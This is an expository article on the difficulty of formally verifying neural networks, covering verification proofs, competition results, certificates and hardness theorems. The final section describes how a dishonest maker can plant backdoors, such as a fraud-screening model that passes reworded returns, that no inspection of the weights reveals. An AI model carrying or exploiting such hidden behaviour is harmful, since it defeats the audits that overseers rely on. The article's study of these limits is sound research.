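The proof splits into two cases, depending on the input to the first unit. If x₁ + x₂ is at most 0, the unit is inactive and y can't be positive. If x₁ + x₂ is at least 0, the unit outputs exactly x₁ + x₂, and the other two units subtract at least x₁ and at least x₂, so y is at most 0. These two cases are enough, although three units could have given eight.

Splitting on ReLU(x₁) first takes more work. The verifier recomputes the triangles in each case, because the ranges have narrowed.

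| Case | Limit on y | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≥ 0 | 2/3 | split on x₂ |
| x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0 | 0 | closed |
| x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≤ 0 | 1/2 | closed |
| x₁ ≤ 0 | 2/3 | split on x₂ |
| x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≥ 0 | 1/2 | closed |
| x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≤ 0 | 0 | closed |

Either finished tree is a certificate for this network. Someone who receives it can check that every split covers both signs and that the limit at every closed case is below 0.6, without working out where to split.

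The number of closed cases measures how hard the property was for this method, which is only an upper limit on how hard the property is. Here, one order of splitting needed four cases and the other needed two, while a person who notices that ReLU(a + b) never exceeds ReLU(a) + ReLU(b) needs none. So when a verifier's tree grows until time runs out, that method has failed, but the network may still have a short certificate.

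Tools can also shorten the tree by using one closed case to rule out possibilities in other branches. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a verifier that has closed the case where units 1 and 3 are both inactive. If a₁ is 1 when unit 1 is active and 0 when it isn't, and a₃ is defined similarly, then any remaining counterexample, anywhere in the tree, must satisfy a₁ + a₃ ≥ 1. Adding this inequality to the other branches may close some of them early. Zhou and colleagues also test whether they can drop a unit from the inequality. If unit 3 being inactive is enough to close the case, the inequality becomes a₃ = 1, which excludes more possibilities. The resulting proofs have fewer cases, but each step is harder to check.

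### Competition results

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) provides the best current evidence on trained networks. Thirteen tools competed. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, ran on a rented machine with one graphics processor. It proved the property in 1,982 instances, refuted it in 1,182, left 208 undecided and got one wrong.

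The tool settled 94% of the instances. In the 2025 competition that Kaulen and colleagues describe, the same tool settled 2,575 of 2,699 instances, or 95%. The two percentages aren't comparable, because several harder benchmarks have since moved into the main track. These are the winner's 2026 results on seven of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Weights | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
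| Drone controller | 275 | under 30 s on average | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

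The collision-avoidance networks are the 300-ReLU networks that Katz and colleagues studied in 2017. Verifying a single property could then take days, and some runs never finished. Three tools now settle all 186 instances within the 116-second limit, and α,β-CROWN settles many of them in about two seconds. The networks and the hardness theorem haven't changed. These networks always had manageable proofs, but researchers took some years to develop methods that find them.

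If a tool's reasoning is sound, a run that ends in "holds" is a proof, because a checker could repeat its steps. So if the tool made no mistakes, every property in the "proved" column has a proof that a computer can check in minutes. Many of these proofs are simple. A deliberately basic entrant, which looks for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation without splitting, proved 544 properties, more than a quarter of the winner's total.

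A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many weights as the larger vision transformer, yet the winner settled every VGG-16 instance. The VGG-16 properties range from letting one pixel change to letting all of them change slightly, and when few pixels can change, few units are undecided. The drone controller is tiny, but only two of the 13 tools proved anything about it. The vision-transformer benchmark excludes images whose property a simple bound could prove and images with a known counterexample, so 123 out of 200 is a success rate on hard cases.

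One benchmark consists of networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, much like the networks in the hardness proofs. Four tools settled all 100 networks. At this size, a network isn't hard to verify just because it has the structure used in those proofs.

### The distance from language models

Fortnow estimates that a frontier model has about a trillion weights, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and more than ten million times as many as the transformers in the competition. Those transformers have two or three layers with three attention heads each. Their designers kept them shallow and narrow, and replaced the usual rescaling step with a simpler one, because larger ones were too hard to verify. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 77 of 200 properties undecided.

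The properties are also much weaker than anything an auditor of a language model would ask for. A typical one is that the label of a particular 32 × 32 image stays the same when each colour value changes by at most 1/255. This has to be proved separately for each image.

The sentence classifiers come closest to language. One of their tasks, for example, is to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with 128 ReLUs classifies the list. The benchmark uses generated rewordings of a sentence and takes the smallest box that contains their lists. The property to prove is that the small network gives the right label everywhere in the box. A proof doesn't cover the language model that produces the lists, and a rewording that wasn't generated may fall outside the box. The property failed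 in 662 of 1,080 cases, although the classifiers had been trained to be robust on boxes of this kind.

### Certificates that others can check

The counts above assume that the tools' "holds" answers are right, and some have not been. In 2025 a tool called NNV got credit for proving 190 of 200 properties of CIFAR-100 classifiers, while α,β-CROWN got credit for counterexamples to 29 of the same 200. At least 19 properties therefore had contradictory answers that both scored as correct. When the organisers rescored the results with an allowance of one millionth for rounding, they counted 19 of NNV's proofs as wrong. (NNV's developers say that one of its methods, intended for large networks, gives only probabilistic guarantees.)

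In 2026 a tool called ACT returned "holds" for all 200 vision-transformer properties, including the 77 that the competition's winner couldn't prove or disprove. Nobody produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. Its answers may be right, but it gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one wrong answer or a counterexample that didn't work.

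Ladner and colleagues have a long-term goal of requiring tools to supply a proof with every "holds" answer. This is more pressing now that AI writes verifiers. A team at Stony Brook University used Claude Code to build the second-placed tool in two months. The organisers found no errors in its answers, but an auditor would struggle to inspect its code, and would not need to if the tool supplied proofs.

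Gokavarapu describes certificates of this kind, which rest on Farkas's lemma, a 1902 result about linear inequalities. If a list of such inequalities has no solution, we can always multiply some of them by positive numbers and add them up to get an obvious contradiction, such as 0 ≤ −1, and those multipliers are the certificate.

In the case x₁ ≥ 0 and x₂ ≤ 0 from the table of splits, ReLU(x₁) = x₁ and ReLU(x₂) = 0, so y = z − x₁, where z is the output of the first unit. A counterexample would need z − x₁ ≥ 0.6.

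| Inequality | Where it comes from | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 2z − x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1 | the triangle for the first unit | ½ |
| −x₁ ≤ 0 | this case | ½ |
| x₂ ≤ 0 | this case | ½ |
| x₁ − z ≤ −0.6 | the supposed counterexample | 1 |

Multiplying each row by its number and adding the results cancels everything on the left and leaves ½ − 0.6 = −0.1 on the right. The four inequalities together therefore imply 0 ≤ −0.1, which is false, so this case contains no counterexample.

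Checking this takes a few multiplications and additions. The checker rejects the certificate if a multiplier is negative, if the variables don't cancel, or if the number on the right isn't below zero. Finding the certificate took more computation, because the verifier had to choose the splits, compute the ranges and solve a linear program for the multipliers. None of that code needs to be trustworthy. The first row does depend on x₁ + x₂ lying between −1 and 1 here, though, and Gokavarapu covers such steps with a second type of certificate, whose multipliers add up to the claimed limit instead of a contradiction.

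The multipliers are exact fractions and the checker never rounds, even if the solver that found the multipliers did. The proof therefore applies to the network computed in exact arithmetic and does not cover rounding in the deployed model.

Gokavarapu also proves that a contradiction among inequalities in d variables never needs more than d + 1 nonzero multipliers. (The example has three variables and uses four.) This keeps the certificate for each case small but does not reduce the number of cases. If the tree has a billion closed cases, the whole certificate contains a billion contradictions and takes correspondingly long to check.

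### Training networks to be easy to verify

The size of the tree depends on the weights, not only on the function they compute. For inputs between −1 and 1, the formulas ReLU(x + 1) − 1 and ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) both equal x. The first has one unit, which is always active and so needs no split. The second has two units, and each is active for some inputs and inactive for others, so both may need to be split.

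The tool Relusplitter uses this fact to make verification harder. Given a network and a property, it turns decided units into undecided ones without changing what the network computes. On a competition benchmark that mixes such networks with their originals, the two best tools settled every case, but the basic entrant that never splits proved only 28 of the 96 true properties. How hard a network is to audit can therefore depend on how the developer wrote the function.

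Training can instead make a network easier to verify. One common method computes ranges for every unit during training. For each training image, it finds the worst outputs that the ranges allow over the whole box of altered images, and it penalises the weights if those outputs include a wrong label. Loose ranges can therefore lead to a penalty even when no altered image would fool the network. This favours weights that give tight ranges and few undecided units, and networks with such weights have short proofs.

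One of the competition's organisers trained six image classifiers in this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 properties of each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. The verifier failed to settle 2,994 of the 60,000 properties, about 5%. Four of the six classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories.

| Allowed change per colour value | Network | Correct on unaltered images | Correct and proved robust | Undecided |
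|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

Properties were easier to settle for the networks trained to withstand larger changes, even though those properties cover larger boxes. But these networks misclassify more than 40% of ordinary photographs, whereas conventionally trained networks classify well over 90% correctly. In the first two rows, the wide network has a lower proved figure than the standard network but may still be more robust, because the verifier ran out of time on some properties. If all the undecided properties held, the wide network would reach 74.6%, against 72.6% for the standard network.

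Few developers of general-purpose models would accept a loss of accuracy this large. Training for verifiability is more attractive for a small component with one critical job, such as the drone controller in the competition, whose designers trained it with verification in mind.

### Compact proofs

Bound propagation goes through a network unit by unit, without using knowledge of what the whole network is doing. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross and colleagues, 2024) tried to shorten proofs by using such knowledge, which mechanistic interpretability seeks by working out from a network's weights what algorithm it carries out. The models were transformers with one attention layer and no feedforward layers, trained to read K numbers and output the largest. The proofs were meant to establish a lower limit on each model's accuracy over all possible inputs.

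Understanding how a model works can greatly shorten a proof about it, as a simplified calculation shows. If there are 64 possible numbers and K is 4, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs, and the most direct proof runs the model on all of them. Suppose someone has found that the model directs its attention to the largest number and copies that number to the output. A verifier can then check, for each of the 64² = 4,096 pairs of numbers, that attention favours the larger one by a wide enough margin. Checking the copying step takes about as many comparisons. The resulting proof is about two thousand times shorter, though it may establish a lower accuracy than the model has.

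*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a verifier takes the weights and an explanation and returns a guaranteed bound on performance. As with any certificate, the guarantee must hold even if the explanation is wrong. A wrong explanation should make the guaranteed accuracy too low to be useful, but never higher than the true accuracy.

Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that more understanding gives shorter proofs. They also found that the tightness of a proof's bound can measure how faithful an explanation is. They couldn't shorten the part of the proof about copying by much, and writing the proofs didn't teach them anything qualitatively new about the models.

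The main obstacle the paper identifies is "compounding structureless errors". An explanation never accounts for everything in the weights, and the small remainders follow no pattern that a short proof could describe. Suppose 100 remainders each add or subtract 0.01. If the signs are random, the total is typically around 0.1. A proof that doesn't examine each remainder has to assume that they all have the same sign, for a total of 1. Additional layers make this worse, because the errors from one layer feed into the next. Bound propagation has a similar problem with deep networks, so understanding a model removes only part of the difficulty. The paper suggests settling for estimates of typical behaviour instead of worst-case guarantees, but those estimates would no longer be proofs.

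*Evaluating Explanations* reports that Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) have continued this line of work. The original study left larger models with feedforward layers and rescaling steps to future research. Both components are standard in every frontier language model.

### Certification from labelled examples

*Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, May 2026) shows that allowing for one extra gate can raise the size of a certificate from manageable to exponential. Its certificates differ from those discussed so far, so the result is a weaker argument against certifying trained models than it may first appear.

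A certificate applies to one function f in a class of functions that a model might compute. It is a set of inputs, each labelled with the correct output, such that any function in the class that agrees with f on those inputs agrees with it everywhere. The person checking sees only inputs and outputs.

Suppose a circuit of s threshold gates, arranged in at least two layers, computes a function f of n bits. (A threshold gate fires when a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set level.) For any input p, we can add a gate that detects p and connect it to the output gate with a large enough weight to override the answer. The new circuit has s + 1 gates and differs from f only on p. There is such a circuit for each of the 2ⁿ inputs, and one labelled example rules out only one of them. Certifying f within the class of circuits with s + 1 gates therefore requires labelled examples of all 2ⁿ inputs.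 This applies to every such f, even those that a polynomial number of examples would certify within the class of circuits with s gates. For transformers, one extra attention head and six extra coordinates in the internal vectors have the same effect.

Certificates remain exponentially large even if we allow a polynomial number of mistakes. Allowing mistakes on a fixed fraction of inputs avoids this, but 1% of two billion inputs is 20 million mistakes. Even where a small certificate exists, the smallest one may be hard to find. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves that, for a related kind of certificate made of examples, deciding whether one of a given size exists is NP-complete.

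None of this limits a proof that uses the weights, as the task in Back de Luca and Fountoulakis's experiments shows. A circuit receives two 10-bit numbers, a and b, and an 11-bit number c, and should fire exactly when c = a + b. Two gates are enough. The first gate fires when a + b − c is at least 1. The output gate takes a + b − c, subtracts 2,048 if the first gate has fired, and fires when the result is at least 0.

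- If c equals a + b, the first gate is off, the sum is 0 and the output gate fires.
- If c is too small, the first gate is on. Since a + b − c is at most 2,046, subtracting 2,048 leaves a negative number, and the output gate stays off.
- If c is too large, the sum is negative from the start and the output gate stays off.

That proves the circuit correct on all 2³¹ inputs, about two billion. A certificate made of labelled examples would have to list every input to rule out circuits with three gates. Someone who can open the file can see that the circuit has two gates, so they don't need to rule out the others.

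The experiments on trained models are more worrying than the theorem for an auditor who can't inspect a model's weights. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained 150 transformers to recognise correct 10-bit additions, and all of them passed checks on up to 20,000 pairs of numbers without an error. On a much larger set of unseen examples, ten of the 150 made mistakes, typically about five each, and no two of the ten failed on the same input. These errors arose from ordinary training, without anyone planting them. Catching all ten faulty models with 95% probability would take 3,010,601 randomly chosen examples, about 96% of the whole test set.

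The other 140 models made no mistakes on the test set, but they may make mistakes on inputs it didn't include. Access to the weights makes a proof possible in principle, but a trained transformer doesn't come with an argument like the three-case one above. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave open whether training produces a narrow enough range of functions to make certification easier than their theorem suggests.

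## Whether random or slightly altered networks are easier to verify

The hardness proofs use networks built from logical formulas, which nobody trains on purpose. Hard networks might therefore be rare, but how rare depends on how the networks are drawn. Finding a factor, for example, is often trivial for a random whole number but hard for the product of two large random primes. Theorists have mostly analysed two ways of drawing networks. In one, every weight is an independent random number, as it usually is before training starts. In the other, an adversary picks the network, and then a little random noise is added to every weight. Auditors need results about trained networks, which follow a different distribution from either.

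### A worst-case network plus noise

Some problems are hard only because of exact coincidences that a small random change would destroy. The best-known example involves the simplex method, an algorithm for linear programming. It is fast in practice, but researchers have constructed inputs that make common versions take exponential time. In 2004 Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng offered an explanation by showing that adding a little random noise to the numbers in any linear program makes the expected running time polynomial. Their approach, called smoothed analysis, takes the worst case over starting instances and the average over the noise.

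Soltanalian showed in July 2026 that adding noise to a neural network's weights and biases doesn't make verification easier in general. It might have, since the hardness proofs rely on weights such as 2/3 and biases such as −½ that fit together exactly. Each weight or bias q becomes q + σZ, where Z is a standard normal random number and σ is the noise level. The result is rounded to a fixed number of binary digits and cut off at −2 and 2. The input region and the output limit don't change.

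Suppose a sound and complete verifier ran in expected time polynomial in the network's size, the number of digits and 1/σ, whatever network the adversary started from. Then efficient randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP. Most theorists doubt this is possible, and they write the assumption that it isn't as NP ⊄ BPP. The theorem holds even for networks with one hidden layer, starting weights between −1 and 1, and a fixed noise level of 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005.

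The proof uses the networks with four ReLUs per clause. Their largest output is 20m/60 if some assignment satisfies all m clauses, and at most 18m/60 if every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false. Soltanalian sets the limit halfway between, at 19m/60, so the noise can change the right answer only if it moves the output by at least m/60 at some input.

To see how far the noise can move the output, suppose it changes one weight into a hidden unit by 0.0005. The inputs lie between 0 and 1, so the sum entering the unit and the unit's output each change by at most 0.0005. The weight on that output is at most 2, so the network's output changes by at most 0.001, twice the change in the parameter. This parameter's influence is therefore 2, and the influences of all the parameters add up to at most 23m. The average size of Z is about 0.8, so the expected total movement is at most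 about 23m × 0.8 × 0.0005, or 0.009m. The margin m/60 is about 0.017m, nearly twice as much. The total is a sum of many independent terms, so it is rarely far from its expected value, and the probability that it reaches the margin is at most e^(−m/8). For 64 clauses, the fewest the proof allows, that probability is less than 0.04%.

A fixed noise level works because the margin and the disturbance both grow in proportion to m. If the unsatisfiable formulas could miss by a single clause, the margin would be 1/6 for every m while the disturbance kept growing, so the noise would have to shrink in proportion to 1/m. Soltanalian checked this by placing up to 128 copies of a 32-ReLU network side by side and finding the noise level at which the influence bound still guarantees the answer half the time. When the margin grew with the number of copies, that level barely changed, from 0.00115 for one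 copy to 0.00113 for 128. When the margin stayed at 1/6, it fell to 0.0000085.

The rest of the proof turns a fast verifier into a fast algorithm for formulas. To find out which kind of formula they have, someone can build its network, add the noise and run the verifier, giving up if it takes 100 times longer than expected. The answer for the noisy network almost always matches the answer for the original.

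The theorem's main limit is that an adversary still chooses the starting network. It shows that hard networks are not isolated points, since no verifier is efficient on average over the neighbourhood of every network. But the hard neighbourhoods may still be a tiny share of all networks. A formula with 64 clauses gives a network with about 900 parameters. If we drew each parameter uniformly between −1 and 1, the chance that all 900 landed within 0.001 of a given network's values would be at most 10⁻²⁷⁰⁰. There are fewer than 10⁵⁰⁰ formulas of that size, so all their neighbourhoods together would still be a negligible share. Soltanalian doesn't claim that trained networks are usually hard to verify, and notes that training might create margins that make them easy to verify.

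An auditor might also want a guarantee that covers every network with weights close to the model's, for example because the hardware rounds the weights. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), verification becomes strictly harder when it has to consider possible weights as well as inputs.

### Random weights and small changes to the input

When every weight is random, the usual robustness question is often easy to settle because the network is not robust. A single linear unit shows why. Let f(x) = w·x, where x has d coordinates of about size 1, so its length is about √d. Draw each weight with variance 1/d, so that w has length about 1. The output is typically about 1 in size because most of the positive and negative terms cancel. Moving x directly along or against w changes the output by about 1 per unit of distance, because the changes in the terms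 all have the same sign. An input that gives an output of the opposite sign is therefore only about one unit away, which is 1/√d of the length of x. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, d is 150,528 and the change is about a quarter of 1%.

Random ReLU networks behave in much the same way near a typical input. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied the gradient, the direction in which the output rises fastest. For inputs of length √d, where d is the input dimension, the output and the length of the gradient are both around 1, and the gradient hardly changes within any distance much smaller than √d. With high probability, a single step along or against the gradient therefore flips the sign of the output, and the length of the step needed doesn't grow with d.

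This work followed *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020), which proved a similar result for deeper networks by following the gradient in many small steps. That proof needed each layer to be much narrower than the one before. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) required only that the widths be polynomially related, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the upper limit on width and allowed a wide range of activation functions. The latest extension, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026), covers convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights at every position in an image. For smooth activation functions, one gradient step succeeds with a probability of at least 95%.

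So if the property is that the sign stays the same within a few units of x, a verifier can take one gradient step, run the network on the result and usually return "fails" with a counterexample. If the distance is much smaller, the property often holds, and a proof can be quick too. Take the two-layer network of Bubeck and colleagues with as many hidden units as inputs. The output can't change faster than the first layer's largest stretching factor, which is about 2 for a random matrix of this shape, and a standard algorithm can compute the factor for the actual matrix. The sign therefore can't change within a distance of |f(x)|/2. The gradient's length is about 0.7, so a gradient step flips the sign at a distance of about 1.4|f(x)|. The two quick methods leave the question open only between these distances. (None of the papers makes this calculation, and the gap widens if the hidden layer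 is much wider than the input.)

Both of the verifier's answers are sound because it checks the counterexample or computes the stretching factor on the given network. Random matrix theory predicts only that the verifier will usually succeed.

Ordinary trained networks can be just as fragile. Daniely and Schacham trained small networks to tell odd digits from even ones, using images scaled to length 28. For most of the 1,000 images they tested, gradient descent found a counterexample a few units away. But Bubeck and colleagues note that networks trained against such attacks resist them better. For such a network, the auditor may not be able to find a counterexample quickly, and would then need a proof that the property holds.

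### Collisions that exist but are hard to find

Random weights can also make a task hard, such as learning a network's function from examples of its inputs and outputs. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights* (2020) shows that most networks with random weights are hard to learn, assuming that no efficient algorithm can refute random logical formulas. An auditor who has the weights doesn't need to learn the function, but some questions about the network are still hard to answer.

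A single layer might read 1,000 bits and output 100 numbers, each a randomly weighted sum of the bits. Its 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs map into a small region of 100-dimensional space, so some pairs of inputs, called collisions, must have almost identical outputs. If the inputs could be any real numbers, linear algebra would quickly give two with exactly the same output. But rounding those inputs to whole numbers spoils the match, and nobody knows an efficient way to fix this.

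In *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss*, Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues (2025) measured the damage by κ, the distance between two outputs divided by the distance expected for two inputs that far apart. For n input bits and m outputs, there are pairs of inputs with κ as small as about 3^(−n/m), but the best efficient algorithms they know of find only pairs with κ of about √(m/n). In the example, these values are 0.00002 and 0.3, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

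They also proved that no efficient algorithm can get far below 1/√n, about 0.03 here, if certain lattice problems are hard. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and a typical problem is to find a grid point other than the origin that is unusually close to the origin. The proof needs these problems to be hard only in the worst case, because an algorithm that found such collisions in typical random matrices could solve every instance of the lattice problems. The result therefore gives average-case hardness for honestly drawn weights, which the NP-hardness proofs don't provide, but it requires a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. For values between 0.03 and 0.3, they have weaker evidence, which rules out only certain kinds of algorithm.

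The result extends to some partly trained networks. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) consider deep networks whose first layer is a random matrix that training leaves unchanged, and whose later layers never shrink or stretch distances too much. Even when the developer is honest, these networks contain collisions that no efficient algorithm can find, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

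Producing the counterexample is the hard part here. Suppose the property is that no two different inputs have outputs closer than some small distance. When counting shows that such a pair, or collision, must exist, a verifier can correctly return "fails" without finding one, just as cryptographers knew that SHA-1 had collisions before anyone had found one. At distances too small for counting to settle whether a collision exists, the verdict itself may be hard to reach, but these papers don't prove that it is.

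### Estimating an average from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, asks instead how to estimate a random network's average output over random inputs, or the probability of a bad output. The usual method is to run the network on N random inputs and take the average, which gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by N. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC conjectures that one can always do at least as well, with about the same amount of computation, by analysing the weights. It calls this the matching sampling principle.

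According to the principle, every network architecture has an estimator that receives the weights, a tolerance ε, and an explanation of the network's structure that is at most about as long as the weights. The estimator takes about as much time as 1/ε² runs of the network, and its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the output. It must also be mechanistic, meaning that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure instead of extrapolating from samples. In the average-case version that ARC uses as a research target, the estimator only has to match sampling over random instances of the architecture.

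ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" but gives an example. Suppose a rough argument gives an estimate of 0 for a network's average output, and the estimator then runs the network on 100 of its 2ⁿ inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1, but a mechanistic estimator would put it at 100/2ⁿ, because it has found no structural reason for the other inputs to give 1 as well.

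The first version of the principle had the same flaw as the program that prints "holds", because the explanation could contain the right average. ARC addresses this by giving the network a second, random input, c. The same explanation must then help the estimator answer the question for a typical c, and it is too short to list the answer for every c. Networks with random weights are the natural place to start because their explanation can be empty. Finding an explanation for a trained network is a separate problem.

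Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, achieved this for random multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are feedforward networks in which each layer connects fully to the next. The three-ReLU network from the discussion of bound propagation illustrates the idea:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂).

Let x₁ and x₂ now be independent standard normal variables. If z is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation s, the average of ReLU(z) is s/√(2π). The standard deviation of x₁ + x₂ is √2, so we can calculate without running the network that the average of y is exactly (√2 − 2)/√(2π), or about −0.23.

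In deeper networks, the sums entering later units are no longer exactly normally distributed. The method of Wu and colleagues therefore passes a list of statistics called cumulants from layer to layer, much as bound propagation passes ranges. The first cumulants are the means, the second are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution is from normal. A longer list gives a better estimate in a wide enough network but takes more computation.

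To reach a squared error of about ε² on networks of a fixed depth with n units per layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the best new algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε². The proof covers polynomial activation functions and values of ε² no larger than about 1/n². In experiments on ReLU networks with 256 units per layer, the best algorithms beat sampling at equal numbers of arithmetic operations, by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and between 10 and 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the versions with the longest lists did worse than sampling. In 2026, ARC ran a contest on random networks with 32 layers. *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32* (Henry, 2026) calibrated the method to that depth for the contest, but sampling methods still scored best in the first phase.

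The advantage over sampling is largest for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. That many samples would almost always contain no such event.

The evidence is less favourable for trained networks. Hilton (2025), in the talk *Low probability estimation*, described earlier experiments on language models with one to four layers and events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The best method that used the models' internal activations did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects for that choice.

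### Why an average doesn't certify every input

A good estimate of an average can't replace a proof about every input. Knowing that y averages −0.23 doesn't tell us whether it ever exceeds 0.6. Similarly, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes how to estimate the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random 3-SAT formula, but such an estimate may not show whether any assignment does. Suppose a formula has 100 variables and exactly one solution, so the fraction is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. An estimator that only matches sampling needs as much time as about 5 × 10³⁰ samples to tell this reliably from zero, which is longer than it takes to try all 2¹⁰⁰ assignments. The matching sampling principle could therefore be true even if P ≠ NP, and it wouldn't make verification efficient.

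The guarantee of Wu and colleagues is also an average over networks. If the expected squared error is ε², at most 1% of random networks can have a squared error above 100ε², but an auditor with a single network can't tell from the theorem whether it is one of them. Sampling has an advantage because its randomness comes from the auditor's choice of inputs. If the output has known limits, the usual error bounds for sampling hold for every network, including one designed to mislead the auditor.

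### What a theorem about trained networks would need

Trained networks don't follow any of the distributions these theorems assume. Training usually starts from independent random weights but adjusts them together to fit the same data, so they don't stay independent. This matters for estimates because, as ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains, particular high-order cumulants that its method ignores can become important in a trained network. Smoothed analysis doesn't describe training either, because developers don't take an adversary's network and add independent noise to every weight.

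A theorem about trained networks would have to derive a property of the final weights from the training data, the architecture, the random initial weights and the rule for updating them. A few theorems of this kind exist for very simple cases. Montanari and Wu cite one about two-layer ReLU networks trained on at most about √d examples, where d is the input dimension. For colour photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, √d is about 388. The theorem assumes an idealised form of gradient descent that ends by classifying every training example correctly, and it concludes that the network isn't robust, as is also the case with random weights.

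An auditor would benefit more from a theorem showing that a specific sound, efficient verifier settles a specific useful property for models trained from most random initializations. The verifier could return "don't know" for the rest. The assumptions about training would then affect only how often it gave a definite answer. If it returned "holds" for the auditor's model, that would prove the property for that model even if the assumptions were wrong. ARC's estimates for random networks lack this protection because their accuracy depends on the weights having the assumed distribution.

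A proof that trained networks are hard to verify would have to show that training on realistic data produces networks that encode a hard problem. Results on networks with a random, untrained first layer come closest, but the hardness comes from that untrained layer, and it applies to finding collisions rather than to deciding whether a network satisfies a property.

Even a perfect description of the distribution wouldn't be enough to predict what any one model does. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis showed with addition transformers that models from the same recipe can differ in whether they make mistakes, so an auditor who knew everything about the recipe would still have to examine the model itself.

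## Models whose maker may have hidden something

Knowing the training recipe doesn't help an auditor if the developer didn't follow it. Nobody chose the inputs on which the ten faulty addition transformers failed, because ordinary training isn't designed to get a model past an audit. A dishonest developer can choose which inputs a model gets wrong and deliver one that looks just like a model from an honest developer.

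*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) gives the example of a tax authority that buys a model to screen returns for fraud. The model classifies 90% of returns correctly, as promised. But its maker can reword the address on any fraudulent return so that the model passes it, and sells this service to tax evaders. Tests on randomly chosen returns are very unlikely to include one of these rewordings. Researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor. The tax authority has the model's weights, so it could try to find the backdoor in them.

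For some classes of models, and under cryptographic assumptions, a maker can hide behaviour that examining the weights does not reveal. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir showed in 2022 that no efficient algorithm can tell such altered models from unaltered ones. The current result, published by Bogdanov and colleagues in July 2026, is that no algorithm can do so reliably, however long it runs.

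### How many honest models a strict verifier can accept

Suppose a verifier receives a model that is either honest or altered, and accepts or rejects it. Its advantage is the share of honest models it accepts minus the share of altered models it accepts. If no verifier has an advantage above e, then for every verifier

share of honest models accepted ≤ share of altered models accepted + e.

A verifier that accepts no altered model therefore accepts at most a share e of the honest ones. If e = 0.01, it rejects at least 99% of honest models. A more lenient verifier that accepts 90% of honest models must also accept at least 89% of altered ones, so its approval is very weak evidence that a model is unaltered. An auditor who initially put the chance of tampering at 10% should still put it at 9.9% or higher after the model passes.

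Releasing only the models that a sound verifier confirms is normally a way around a hard verification problem. But when a model's maker may have hidden something, this policy would block almost every honest developer.

The limit applies to an audit of a single file, and the argument for it doesn't involve a second model. The percentages are probabilities over the random draw of that file and any random choices the auditor makes. If a coin toss decides whether the auditor receives an honest model or an altered one, the auditor's chance of guessing correctly is ½ plus half the advantage, or at most 50.5%.

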